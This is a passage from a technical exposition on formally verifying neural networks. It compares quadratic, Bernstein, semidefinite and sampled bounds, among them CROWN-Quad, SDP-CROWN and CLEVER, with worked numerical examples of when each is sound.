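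4.9 − 3(2 + x₁ + x₂)²/16 − 2x₁ + 2x₂.

Its minimum over the square is 0.15, so the verifier returns "verified". But f(1, −1) = −0.1, so the certificate is false. The only error is in the parabola, which equals 0.75 at y = 1, where ReLU equals 1. The interval, the sign rule and the minimisation are all correct.

Testing a few random points on [−1, 3] would show that this bound is unsound. No number of points would reveal the error if every interval in the test suite extended at least as far below zero as above it.

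*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula safely, as an approximation of ReLU and not as a bound. It computes how far ReLU rises above the parabola and how far it drops below, then adds that range of error to the neuron's output. The range can be computed exactly for ReLU because the difference is quadratic on each side of zero, so its extremes are at the ends of that side's interval or at the single stationary point. On [−1, 3] the error runs from −3/16 to 1/3. Raising the parabola by 1/3 therefore makes it a sound upper bound, and the lower bound on f becomes about −0.18, still much better than the line's −0.6.

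### What the CROWN paper proves

The CROWN paper describes a variant with quadratic bounds, CROWN-Quad, in a short section and an appendix. Zhang, Weng and colleagues add a term ηy² to each of the two lines and derive the resulting bound on the output. They assume without proof that the new functions lie on the correct sides of the activation. The paper tabulates the lines for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid, but neither passage on quadratic bounds gives values of η and α for these functions.

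That leaves a step for the reader to fill in, but it is not a mistake. For ReLU, the step holds for any lower parabola that satisfies η|l| ≤ α ≤ 1 − ηu. It would fail for a parabola like the one in the false certificate, and nothing in the derivation would show the failure.

The propagation follows the same sign rule as before. In the simplest case, with one neuron whose input is y = Wx + b and whose output has weight w, substituting y into the bound w(ηy² + αy + γ) gives

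wηW²x² + w(2ηb + α)Wx + w(ηb² + αb + γ).

The appendix does this with matrices, but its printed formulas contain errors. They omit the output layer's bias, leave a slope factor out of the constant, and, in the linear term, omit the weight matrix and double the part that comes from α. Redoing the substitution corrects all of these errors, so the argument still holds, but a programmer who copied the printed formulas would not get a valid bound.

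Zhang, Weng and colleagues carry the quadratic bound back through only one layer of activations. A second round would have to bound products of different neurons' outputs, which the sign rule for single terms doesn't cover. In a network with one hidden layer, one round is enough to reach the input. In a deeper network, the method stops at an earlier layer and lets that layer's outputs vary independently within their intervals. This is sound if the intervals are correct, but it loses the dependencies between neurons that made CROWN tight. The paper reports that on small two-layer networks, CROWN-Quad and the linear version with adaptive slopes gave the largest certified radii of the approximate methods.

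The paper suggests a straight line for every upper bound and a parabola with η > 0 for the lower bounds, so that the function bounding h from below is convex and the final minimisation stays manageable. The parabola that failed earlier was an upper bound, so this version does not use it.

The restriction also removes most of the benefit. Take h(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2 for x between −1 and 1, which has the minimum 0. CROWN's rule picks the slope 1 for the lower line and gives −0.5. The parabola x(x + 1)/2 turns h into x²/2 and gives the exact minimum, but so does a line of slope 0.5. In every network with one hidden layer, the best slopes give the same minimum as using ReLU itself in place of the lower bounds, because ReLU(y) is the largest value of ay over slopes a between 0 and 1. A curve below ReLU can't improve on that. So the lower parabola helps compared with a fixed slope, which was the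 alternative in 2018, but not compared with the slope search that Lyu and colleagues introduced a year later.

An upper parabola can give a better bound than any choice of slopes, as the opening example showed. But it enters the lower bound on h with a negative weight, so the function to be minimised bends downwards, which makes it hard to minimise.

### The minimum of a curved bound

For the convex version, Zhang, Weng and colleagues use projected gradient descent. Each iteration takes a step against the gradient and, if the resulting point is outside the region, replaces it with the nearest point in the region. They report that this "usually converges within a few iterations".

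A lower bound must be at or below the minimum, but the value at any point the search visits is at or above it. Suppose the final function is g(x) = (x − 0.5)² − 0.02 on the interval [0, 1]. A search that stops at x = 0.7 returns 0.02, and the verifier wrongly reports a proof that g is positive on the whole interval, although its minimum is −0.02. Unlike the slope search of α-CROWN, this search can't stop early without risking an unsound bound.

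The paper computes certified radii by binary search, raising ε when the computed bound is positive and lowering it otherwise. The search ends where the bound is barely above zero, so even a slight overestimate of the minimum makes the radius too large.

The repair is cheap when g is convex. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangents, so for any point xₜ where the search has stopped,

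g(xₜ) + the minimum over x in C of ∇g(xₜ)·(x − xₜ)

is at most the true minimum of g. The second part is the minimum of a linear function, so the dual-norm formula applies again. On the ball of radius ε around x₀, the corrected bound is

g(xₜ) + ∇g(xₜ)·(x₀ − xₜ) − ε‖∇g(xₜ)‖q.

This takes almost no extra computation because the program has already computed the gradient. In the example, the gradient at 0.7 is 0.4, and the minimum of 0.4(x − 0.7) on [0, 1] is −0.28. The corrected bound is −0.26, so the verifier correctly returns "unknown".

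The correction becomes small as the search approaches the minimum. For example, if g is (x − 0.5)² + 0.02, the property is true, but stopping at 0.7 gives a lower bound of −0.22, which doesn't prove it. Stopping at 0.51 gives 0.0201 − 0.0102 = 0.0099, which is positive and therefore proves it. The paper's description of CROWN-Quad doesn't include this correction, so the reader has to supply this step too.

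The repair fails if g isn't convex, because the tangent can then lie above the function. An example is g(x) = 1 − x² + 0.1x on [−1, 1]. A search that starts at 0.5 moves right, because g falls in that direction, and ends at x = 1 with the value 0.1. The true minimum is −0.1, at x = −1. The slope at x = 1 is −1.9, so the tangent's minimum over the interval is also at x = 1, and the formula returns 0.1 with no correction.

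A function that bends downwards or is straight in every direction has its minimum over a box at a corner. With two inputs, as in the three-neuron network, a program can try all four corners, but a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit gives a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. An indefinite quadratic, which bends upwards in some directions and downwards in others, may have its minimum in the interior of a face, so even checking every corner is not enough. Minimising such a function over a box is NP-hard, although efficient exact methods exist for a Euclidean ball. Methods that keep the curvature therefore need a way to compute a guaranteed lower bound without searching for the minimum.

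### Bernstein polynomials

One way is to rewrite the polynomial. For y in [l, u], let t = (y − l)/(u − l), which runs from 0 to 1. Any quadratic function of y can be written as

b₀(1 − t)² + 2b₁t(1 − t) + b₂t².

The three factors (1 − t)², 2t(1 − t) and t² are never negative and always add up to 1. The function's value is therefore a weighted average of the Bernstein coefficients b₀, b₁ and b₂, so it can't be smaller than the smallest of them. With several inputs, the factors are products of such terms, and the same argument applies.

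The function with (2 + x₁ + x₂)²/4 at the start of this section has nine coefficients, the smallest of which is −0.1, at the corner (1, −1). Corner coefficients are true values of the function, so this bound is exact. The bound can also be loose. For example, (x − 0.5)² − 0.02 on [0, 1] has the coefficients 0.23, −0.27 and 0.23, which give a bound of −0.27. Splitting the interval at 0.5 raises the bound to −0.02, the true minimum.

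How the program bounds the polynomial can matter as much as the choice of parabola. Kochdumper and colleagues expand the polynomial and bound each term separately to get their intervals, which is faster. For the three-neuron network with the raised parabola, this method gives a bound of about −0.93, which is worse than the one from the straight line.

Bernstein polynomials also give an upper bound for ReLU with a short proof. The quadratic version has as its coefficients the values of ReLU at l, the midpoint and u. At any y in [l, u], it is a weighted average of these three values, and the same weights average the three points to y. Since ReLU is convex, the weighted average of its values is at least ReLU(y). On [−1, 3] the bound is (y + 1)/2 + (y + 1)²/16.

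The choices so far compare as follows, using the exact minimum over the square for each. The true minimum of f is −0.1.

| Upper function for ReLU on [−1, 3] | Sound? | Value at y = 1 | Resulting bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 0.75(y + 1) | yes | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| 3(y + 1)²/16 | no | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 3(y + 1)²/16 + 1/3 | yes | 1.083 | −0.183 |
| Bernstein, (y + 1)/2 + (y + 1)²/16 | yes | 1.25 | −0.35 |
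| (y + 1)²/4 | yes | 1 | −0.1 |

Among parabolas on this interval, the Bernstein upper bound is not the tightest in the least-squares sense, although Fatnassi and colleagues describe it that way. The bound (y + 2)²/8 is also sound and has a smaller squared error. The soundness of their method doesn't depend on this claim, which is only about tightness.

Their tool applies these polynomials layer by layer from the input forwards, and the proof for this step differs from CROWN's. Suppose that a polynomial P(x) lies on or below a neuron's input y. The tool uses L(P(x)) as the lower bound on the neuron's output. A parabola L can fall and then rise, so L(P(x)) may be larger than L(y). The bound is still sound, because L(P(x)) ≤ ReLU(P(x)) ≤ ReLU(y). To guarantee the first inequality, the interval has to contain the values of P as well as those of y.

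Each layer doubles the polynomial degree, so the degree can reach 2ᵏ after k layers. In the original form of the method, the number of coefficients is exponential in the number of inputs. Fatnassi and colleagues reduce memory use by storing each polynomial as a flat table instead of an array with one dimension per input.

### Exact relations and semidefinite certificates

A quadratic inequality can also relate a neuron's input y to its output z, with no upper or lower function at all. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, state the standard description of ReLU:

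z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z(y − z) ≥ 0.

If the first two conditions hold, the product in the third cannot be positive, so it must be 0. Then z = 0 or z = y, which together with the first two conditions gives exactly z = ReLU(y). These conditions are the same on every interval, so this step does not depend on an activation bound that could be wrong.

What remains is to draw a conclusion from the inequalities. Take the one-neuron network in which z = ReLU(x) and x lies between −2 and 2. To show that z is at most 2, write

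2 − z = ¼(4 − x²) + ½z(x − z) + ¼(x − z)² + ¼(z − 2)².

Multiplying out the right-hand side shows that the two sides are equal. The first term is nonnegative because of the input region, the second because of the ReLU conditions, and the other two because they are squares. So the property 2.1 − ReLU(x) > 0 holds with a margin of 0.1, and anyone can check the proof without trusting the program that found it.

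A semidefinite program searches for the multipliers, here ¼ and ½. The squares at the end correspond to a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, meaning that the quadratic expression it defines is never negative. Any multipliers that pass this test give a valid bound, apart from rounding error, so a solver that hasn't found the best ones gives a looser bound that is still sound. Because the matrix contains products of different neurons' values, the method can use connections between neurons that CROWN ignores when it bounds each activation separately.

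*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the running time of semidefinite programming methods grows roughly as the cube of the number of neurons, and calls these methods prohibitive for networks with more than ten thousand neurons, even with the best solvers. It instead uses semidefinite programming to derive a new linear bound, which a verifier such as α-CROWN can propagate in the usual way.

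Their bound is for regions that are balls in the Euclidean norm. Suppose that 100 inputs x₁ to x₁₀₀ lie in such a ball of radius 1 around the origin, and that the verifier needs a lower bound on minus the sum of their ReLUs. Each input on its own can be anywhere in [−1, 1], so the upper line for each ReLU is (xᵢ + 1)/2, and the total is

−½(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀) − 50.

This allows for all the inputs being at ±1 together, which would put them at distance 10 from the origin. The theorem that Chiu and colleagues prove keeps the slopes and replaces the constant −50 with

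−½(λ + 25/λ), for any λ > 0.

The best choice is λ = 5, which gives a bound of −5, one tenth the magnitude of −50. This tenfold improvement is the largest that their theory allows with 100 neurons, because the limit is the square root of the number of neurons. The choice λ = 10 gives −6.25, which is looser but also valid. The verifier can therefore search for λ as it does for the slopes and stop at any point. The final function is linear, and the dual-norm formula gives its minimum.

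On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and Euclidean perturbations, Chiu and colleagues verified 63.5% of the images, taking 73 seconds per image. α-CROWN verified 2.5% and β-CROWN 5.0%. A crude method that multiplies together the Lipschitz constants of the layers, which measure their sensitivity, verified 47.5% in almost no time. Chiu and colleagues attribute the poor results of ordinary bound propagation to replacing the ball with the box around it, as in the example.

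### Curved bounds for tanh

No finite set of quadratic inequalities describes tanh exactly, because tanh isn't algebraic. *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (2023) points out that this limit applies to every non-algebraic function, and suggests enclosing such a function between two piecewise linear functions, which ReLUs can represent. This approach also requires a proof that the function lies between the two bounds.

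Let z = tanh(y). Two inequalities are easy to prove for all real y. The first is 1 − z² ≥ 0, which holds because tanh stays between −1 and 1. The second is z(y − z) ≥ 0, which holds because z has the same sign as y and is no further from zero. Both are loose. Khalife and colleagues add inequalities that follow the curve closely for y between −20 and 20. They fit each candidate to sample points and note that this guarantees nothing between the samples, so they must prove the candidate separately before using it.

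The proof works with polynomials, so they first enclose tanh in a strip around a polynomial p:

p(y) − e ≤ z ≤ p(y) + e,

where e is a proved limit on the distance between tanh and p. They cut the interval into ten pieces. On the two outer ones, beyond −6 and 6, p is a constant, and on the other eight it is a polynomial of degree seven. The limit e comes from the standard error formula for such polynomials, with an allowance for rounding the coefficients.

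For each piece, a solver then looks for a certificate that the candidate q(y, z) is nonnegative everywhere in the strip. Like the proof for the one-neuron network, the certificate expresses q as a sum of squares plus the inequalities that define the strip, each multiplied by a sum of squares. If the solver finds a certificate for all ten pieces, q ≥ 0 holds on the strips and therefore on the graph of tanh. If it doesn't, Khalife and colleagues discard the candidate. Eight candidates passed, and adding 1 − z² ≥ 0 gives nine inequalities, which they also verified with Frama-C, a tool for proving properties of programs.

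The proof covers only inputs from −20 to 20, so they checked that every pre-activation interval in their tests lay in that range. They generated 100 random tanh networks of each of 27 shapes and compared the widths of the output intervals. Using only the two easy inequalities instead of the nine made the intervals 39 to 95% wider. CORA, which propagates sets called zonotopes, gave intervals 10 to 36% wider than the nine inequalities did. α-CROWN's intervals were about 8% narrower on average with 16 neurons per layer, but with 64 they were wider for every shape, by up to 27%.

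The largest of these networks had 40 inputs and six hidden layers of 64 neurons, making it much smaller than the image classifiers in the competition. The semidefinite method took about 378 seconds on it, compared with 22 seconds for α-CROWN on a graphics processor and about an eighth of a second for CORA.

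## Why some tools use estimates instead of proved bounds

Khalife and colleagues could prove their inequalities for tanh because tanh is one fixed function of one variable, so a single proof covers every neuron. Some tools instead bound the whole network, and each network is a new function of many variables. Several of these tools have measured the network at sample points and used the result in place of the proved bound that the theory requires.

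These tools usually estimate a Lipschitz constant. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of g on a region if g(x) and g(x′) never differ by more than L times the distance between x and x′. Suppose g is the margin by which a classifier prefers its chosen class to some other class. If g(x₀) = 0.6 and L = 3, no input closer than 0.2 to x₀ can reduce the margin to zero. This radius is smaller than necessary if L is too large, and can be unsound if L is too small.

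### Reasons for not proving the bound

Some tools use estimates because they have no formula for the quantity they need. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) wanted Lipschitz constants for image classifiers with up to 150,528 input values. Earlier researchers had derived a formula for smooth networks with one hidden layer, but Weng and colleagues note that a formula is hard to derive for deeper networks.

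A proved bound may also be too loose. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid constant for a network of any depth, but the product is often far above the smallest valid one. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) had the same problem in *ReachNN*, which approximates neural network controllers with Bernstein polynomials. Their theorem bounds the approximation error, but for a network with a Lipschitz constant of 10 and two inputs that each range over an interval of width 0.1, it guarantees an error of at most 0.01 only when the polynomial has degree at least 5,000 in each input.

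*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) uses an estimate because computing its bound exactly at every training step would take too much time and memory. Both grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons. In a test on a single layer, the exact calculation ran out of memory at somewhat over 50,000 neurons, while the estimate still ran at 4.2 million.

Some users only want to rank networks. Researchers usually compared networks by the size of the disturbance an attack needed to change the label, so the ranking depended on which attack they used. Weng and colleagues wanted a score that didn't depend on the attack. They compare it to BLEU, which people use to score generated text without expecting a proof.

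### How CLEVER computes its score

Their score is called CLEVER. Let g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x), where c is the class that the network predicts for x₀ and j is another class. For a smooth network, the smallest valid L on the ball of radius R around x₀ is the largest value of ‖∇g(x)‖q there, where q is the index of the dual norm. Weng and colleagues prove that no disturbance smaller than both g(x₀)/L and R can change the label to j, and they extend the result to ReLU networks. The algorithm then replaces L with an estimate:

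1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball and compute the norm of the gradient of g at each.
2. Keep the largest of these norms.
3. Repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to them. This distribution has a highest possible value, and the fitted highest value becomes the estimate of L.
5. Divide g(x₀) by the estimate. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

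The fit is used because the largest of 512,000 sampled norms will usually be smaller than the true maximum. According to extreme value theory, if the maxima of ever larger samples converge to a distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit, and that limit can be higher than every sampled value.

The theory doesn't establish how many samples are enough, and its premise fails for ReLU networks. Their gradient takes only finitely many values, one for each linear piece, so the maxima of very large samples are all the same number and have no distribution to fit. Weng and colleagues tested the fit statistically and found no significant mismatch for nearly all images. But the test only compares the fit with the sampled maxima, so it can't detect a steep region that the samples missed.

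If an attack changes the label at distance d, the true radius is at most d, so a score above d is wrong. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the score exceeded the attack distance for 25% of the tested images, with the least likely class as the target and Euclidean distance. For the two other large networks, the figure was at most 4%. The worst case is a small CIFAR-10 network with one smooth hidden layer, the kind for which a formula did exist. With the runner-up class as the target, its average score was 0.599, but the attack changed the label at an average distance of 0.262.

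The scores can also mislead when used to rank networks. On a network for handwritten digits, replacing ReLU with a capped version raised the average score for the least likely class from 1.257 to 3.312. Weng and colleagues take such increases as a sign that the defence works. Yet the stronger of their two Euclidean attacks needed an average distance of 2.377 before the change and 2.349 after.

Zhang and four colleagues had all worked on CLEVER. In their CROWN paper, published later in 2018, they write that CLEVER can reflect a network's level of robustness but "is not a certified lower bound".

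### The dispute over gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, had already objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network to round each input value to one of 255 levels per unit. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, which random samples almost never hit, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and gives it a very high score.

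A staircase function has no Lipschitz constant, so the theorem does not cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which has one. A single ramp is enough to show the effect. Let the margin be g(x) = 1 − 0.1x, with an additional drop of 2 between x = 0.5 and x = 0.5 + 10⁻⁹. With x₀ = 0 and R = 1, the probability that all 512,000 samples miss the ramp is more than 99.9%. If they do, every sampled gradient has size 0.1, so the estimate of L is 0.1 and the score is 1, even though the label changes just past 0.5. The true L is about two billion, which gives a sound radius of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, too small to be useful.

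Goodfellow adds that computers round numbers, so every function they compute is either constant or changes in steps. For example, a sigmoid neuron far from zero can have a gradient that the computer rounds to exactly zero. CLEVER can't detect this, so a user with a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is for network designers, who know whether their network contains a staircase. A designer can run the input through the staircase but compute the gradient as if it weren't there. The researchers tried this on a 121-layer image classifier, using 100 images and the runner-up class as the target. The masking no longer inflated the score, which averaged 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 when they reduced each colour from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

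That answers the staircase example, but only for a designer who knows where the masking is, so Goodfellow's point about undetected failures still applies. The corrected score also describes the network without the staircase. With 3-bit colours, a brightness of 31 becomes 0 and 32 stays 32, so a change of one level in the image can become a change of 32 levels in the network's input. A Lipschitz constant of the network alone doesn't account for that jump.

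The reply also introduces a second version of the score, which uses the curvature of g. If b is the size of the gradient at x₀ and M is the largest curvature in the ball, the radius is

(−b + √(b² + 2M·g(x₀)))/M, or R if that is smaller.

This is also a theorem, and the algorithm again estimates M from samples. For runner-up targets on one network, the new score was higher than the old one for 82% of images. Weng and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it would be if both methods were sound. Both scores are estimates, though, so the higher one may be further above the true value.

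### Random projections in certified training

Certified training chooses a network's weights so that a verifier can prove as much as possible about the trained network. Wong and colleagues use linear bounds much like those of Fast-Lin and apply the dual-norm formula at the end. For an ℓ∞ ball, the formula uses ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the verifier must compute one such sum for each neuron it bounds. The exact method takes a lot of computation because it has to work out all the coefficients.

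The estimate avoids computing them one by one. Let r be a vector of independent random numbers from the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. Then v·r also has a Cauchy distribution, scaled by ‖v‖₁, so the median of |v·r| is ‖v‖₁. The program can compute v·r by sending r through the linear steps of the calculation, without writing out v. It does this for perhaps 50 random vectors and takes the median of the absolute values. An average wouldn't work, because the mean of |v·r| is infinite.

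An error in this estimate does little harm during training. It changes the size of a training step and so slightly changes the final weights, but any later proof depends only on those weights. Wong and colleagues trained the same small network for handwritten digits with exact computation and with projections. The robust error, an upper limit on the share of test images that any attack within the ball could make the network misclassify, was 4.48% after exact training and 4.99% after training with projections. Projections also let them train much larger networks on CIFAR-10, where the best robust error for ε = 2/255 fell from 80% to 46.1% for a single network.

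Certifying with the same estimate is unsound. In the three-neuron network with the constant 4.9, the linear bound was 3.4 − 2.75x₁ + 1.25x₂, so ‖v‖₁ is 4 and the minimum is 3.4 − 4 = −0.6. Any estimate of ‖v‖₁ below 3.4 makes the computed minimum positive, and the verifier then certifies a false property. With 50 projections, this happens roughly a quarter of the time. In a deeper network, an estimate that is too low also makes the pre-activation intervals too narrow, which can make the lines unsound.

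Wong and colleagues point out that a user can compute the exact bound at test time, when the program no longer has to store gradients. The final certificate would then be sound regardless of how the network was trained. However, they also write that all results use 50 projections unless otherwise noted, so it is unclear whether the reported robust errors come from the exact bound.

### A failure probability with a proof

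Li, Hastie and Church (2007), in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l_1*, explain that the median is inaccurate with few projections and that an explicit limit on how often it is far off is difficult to derive. They derive such limits for other estimators, including one based on the geometric mean. Wong and colleagues use the geometric mean estimator in an appendix to construct a certificate with a proved failure probability.

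For example, one network for handwritten digits needs 6,572 estimates for a single certificate. To keep the total chance of failure at 1%, each estimate may be too low with a probability of at most 1.5 in a million. Dividing the geometric mean of 200 projections by 0.78 gives a result that is too low at most 26% of the time. The largest of ten independent results is too low only if all ten are, which has a probability of about 0.26¹⁰, or 1.4 in a million. This takes 2,000 projections per estimate and loosens the bound, because the largest result is usually well above the true norm.

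The appendix doesn't mention that the limit on failures applies only to coefficients fixed before the program draws the random numbers. In a deep network, the later coefficients depend on intervals computed from earlier draws, so the program has to draw new random numbers for each layer.

The 1% is the chance that the verifier's own random numbers cause a wrong result, whatever network and image the user supplies. Meng and colleagues describe a different use of probability, quantitative verification, which counts how many inputs have the desired output. A region proved to be 99.9% safe can still contain a counterexample. CLEVER gives neither kind of guarantee, since its score has no proved failure probability.

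A proved error probability applies to a single certificate, so 10,000 certificates that each have up to a 1% chance of being invalid could include 100 invalid ones on average. The 1% guarantee also no longer holds if a user repeats a failed attempt with new random numbers until it succeeds.

### Polynomials fitted to a controller

Tools for neural network controllers use samples differently. The controller reads the state of a physical system at regular intervals and sets the control input. A reachability tool computes a set that should contain every state the system can reach. Huang and colleagues replace the controller κ with a polynomial P plus an error of at most e. Their theorem about the reachable set requires |κ(x) − P(x)| ≤ e for every x in the current set of states.

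Because the theoretical value of e is so loose, Huang and colleagues also compute one from samples. They cut the set into small boxes and measure |κ − P| at the centre of each. Between the centre and any other point of the box, κ can change by at most L times half the box's diagonal, and so can P if it has the same Lipschitz constant. Therefore e can be the largest measured error plus L times the diagonal. They call this "error estimation", but it comes with a proof that covers the points between the samples. They compute L layer by layer from intervals, while CLEVER uses sampled gradients.

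The proof has a gap, however. With one input, the polynomial has the same Lipschitz constant as the network, but with two it may not. For example, a network that computes the distance from the origin on the unit square has L = 1, but its Bernstein polynomial of degree one in each input, x₁ + x₂ − (2 − √2)x₁x₂, has a slope of √2 at the origin. With m inputs, the polynomial's constant is at most √m times L, so multiplying the added term by (1 + √m)/2 repairs the proof. For two inputs, this increases the term by about 21%.

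The number of samples grows quickly with the number of inputs. With L = 10, intervals of width 0.1 and an added term of at most 0.01, two inputs need about 20,000 samples and four need 1.6 billion. On one benchmark with a two-input ReLU controller, ReachNN took 3,184 seconds, while Sherlock, a tool limited to ReLU, took 41. Unlike Sherlock, ReachNN could also handle controllers that mix ReLU and tanh.

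*POLAR* (2021) instead applies Bernstein polynomials to one activation function at a time and carries a polynomial and an error interval through the layers. With a single variable, dense sampling takes little computation. For tanh on an interval of length 2, a thousand samples reduce the added term to 0.002. Kochdumper and colleagues also offer a least-squares fit to samples as one way to choose the parabola for each neuron. The fit alone doesn't guarantee soundness, which depends on the error range they add afterwards.

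### When an honest estimate is useful

People usually defend unproved estimates by arguing that a rough answer about a large network is more useful than a proof about a tiny one. This is reasonable when a wrong estimate can only waste effort. For example, Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the CLEVER score and the best known attack may mean that a stronger attack exists, and anyone can test this by looking for one. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) uses sampled trajectories to choose the directions in which to bound a reachable set. It computes the Lipschitz constants for the bounds with a convex program, so badly chosen directions only make the set looser.

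The defence of using estimates fails when somebody labels an estimate "certified", because readers then assume it holds for every input in the region. It also fails when another program uses the estimate as a bound. A reachability tool computes each set of states from the previous one, so if the error term is too small at the first step, none of the later sets is guaranteed to contain every reachable state.

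The next program may also need any error to be on a particular side. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes two cases for controllers. If a tool computes forwards from the starting states, the proof stays sound when the set is too large, but if it computes backwards to find the states that are certain to reach a goal, any error must make the set too small. An unproved estimate may be wrong in either direction, so it supports neither proof.

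CLEVER and the random projections date from 2018, and part of the case for them has weakened because verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and SDP-CROWN now compute proved bounds for networks with tens of thousands of neurons. Verifiers still use samples to look for counterexamples, since one genuine counterexample disproves the property. SobolBox also bases its "unsat" answers on samples, and these count as claims of proof because the competition has no answer for "probably".

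## How a fitted bound is made sound

CLEVER and SobolBox do not correct their sampled results. Other tools also fit bounds to samples, but then shift each bound until it is provably on the correct side of the activation function. Because the shift makes the bound sound, the quality of the fit affects only tightness, and a tool can use any fitting method, even guessing.

### Fit, bound and shift

Suppose a program has a candidate upper line p(y) for an activation function σ on [l, u]. The error e(y) = σ(y) − p(y) is positive wherever the line is too low. If e(y) never exceeds some number M on the interval, then

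σ(y) = p(y) + e(y) ≤ p(y) + M for every y in [l, u],

so the line raised by M is a sound upper bound. That is the whole proof. It works equally well if p is a plane or a parabola, and Kochdumper and colleagues' raised parabola was an example. For a lower bound, the program lowers the candidate by a number that p(y) − σ(y) never exceeds.

M can be larger than the true maximum of the error but not smaller, so the largest error among some samples isn't enough.

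The simplest rigorous M comes from a grid. For tanh on [−1, 1], with a candidate slope of 0.816 and grid points at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the line 0.816y + 0.0545 is above tanh at all five points. It is still unsound, because it is about 0.0002 below tanh at y = 0.46.

ReachNN's argument about small boxes also applies here. If the grid has spacing δ and includes both ends, every y is within δ/2 of a grid point. If the slope of the error is also at most L in absolute value, raising the line by Lδ/2 makes it sound everywhere. In the example, the slope of tanh is between 0.419 and 1, so the slope of the error is at most 0.4 in absolute value, and the shift is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

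That is hundreds of times more than the line needed. A finer grid reduces the excess only in proportion to the spacing. A limit on curvature helps more. If the error's second derivative is at most C in size, a shift of Cδ²/8 is enough, because the error can't rise further than that above the chord between two neighbouring grid points. For tanh, C is about 0.77, so with 41 grid points the shift is about 0.00024, compared with 0.01 under the slope rule.

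### The safe side of a tangent search

For tanh on [−1, 1], the tangent and chord rules give an upper line with slope 0.816. The line starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it at a point d near 0.458. The search for d stops at a nearby point t, and whether the bound is sound despite the error in t depends on which line the program then draws.

| Search stops at | Tangent to the curve at t | Line from the left end with the curve's slope at t |
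|---|---|---|
| t = 0.4, below d | unsound: 0.056 too low at y = −1 | sound |
| t = 0.5, above d | sound | unsound: 0.044 too low at y = 0.5 |

The curve is steeper at 0.4 than at d. A line with the curve's slope at 0.4 stays above the curve if it is drawn from the left end, but if it is drawn through the curve's point at 0.4, it is below the curve at the left end. At 0.5 the curve is less steep than at d, so the line from the left end drops below the curve and the line through the point at 0.5 stays above it. A program might also join the left end to the curve's point at t. That line is unsound whether t is less than or greater than d, because it is always less steep than the line that touches the curve at d.

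Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, draw the tangent at t, so their search has to stop at or above d. They prove that a tangent on the positive side is a sound upper line if it is on or above the curve at the single point y = l. A binary search can use this test by keeping one point whose tangent fails and one whose tangent passes. It must return the point that passes, not the midpoint.

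Henriksen and Lomuscio's own search, in the verifier VeriNet, needs no test. It starts at t = u. At each step it draws the chord from the left end to the curve at t, then moves t to the positive point where the curve has the same slope as that chord. No such chord is steeper than the line that touches at d, and the curve gets less steep as y grows, so the new point can't be below d. For tanh on [−1, 1], the search goes from 1 to 0.534, 0.4602 and 0.4583. They prove that every step moves closer to d without passing it, so the program can stop after any number of steps.

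They also prove which sound line leaves the smallest area above the curve. If the chord between the two ends is sound, it is the best line. Otherwise the best line is the tangent at the midpoint if that is sound, or the tangent at d if it isn't. On [−1, 3] the midpoint is 1, which is above 0.458, so its tangent is sound and the program doesn't need to search. On [−1, 1] the midpoint is 0, and its tangent is unsound.

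Zhang and colleagues, who gave the sigmoid example in which closer lines produced a looser output bound, also compared VeriNet with DeepCert and RobustVerifier, two other tools that use hand-derived lines for S-shaped functions. VeriNet certified the largest average radius on 13 of the 20 networks and DeepCert on the other 7, and their average radii never differed by more than 3%. For networks with no negative weights, Zhang and colleagues derived lines that they prove are the best possible for the network as a whole. In the cases their proofs cover, they report certified radii up to 251% larger than those of the earlier tools.

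A program can also search for good tangent points. In *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, König, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give every neuron the same starting point and multiplier. If the tangent at the starting point is unsound, the program repeatedly multiplies the point by the multiplier until the tangent is sound. For tanh with l = −1, a starting point of 0.3 and a multiplier of 1.6 give a sound tangent at 0.48 after one step, while a starting point of 0.1 and a multiplier of 2 give one at 0.8 after three.

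An optimiser called SMAC tries different pairs of starts and multipliers for each verification problem and keeps the pair that gives the highest lower bound on the network's output. Each pair requires a new pass through the whole network, with new intervals and new checks. A poor choice of pair does not make the result unsound, because the program checks each neuron's line before using it. König and colleagues report that the average lower bound improved by 25% over the previous best method.

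### Planes for recurrent networks

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a sound recording, one piece at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. At each step it multiplies the outputs of different neurons, which produces terms such as σ(x)tanh(y) and σ(x)y, where σ is the sigmoid. The upper and lower bounds on such a term are planes over a rectangle of values of x and y. The term's surface is neither convex nor concave, and no formula gives the best plane.

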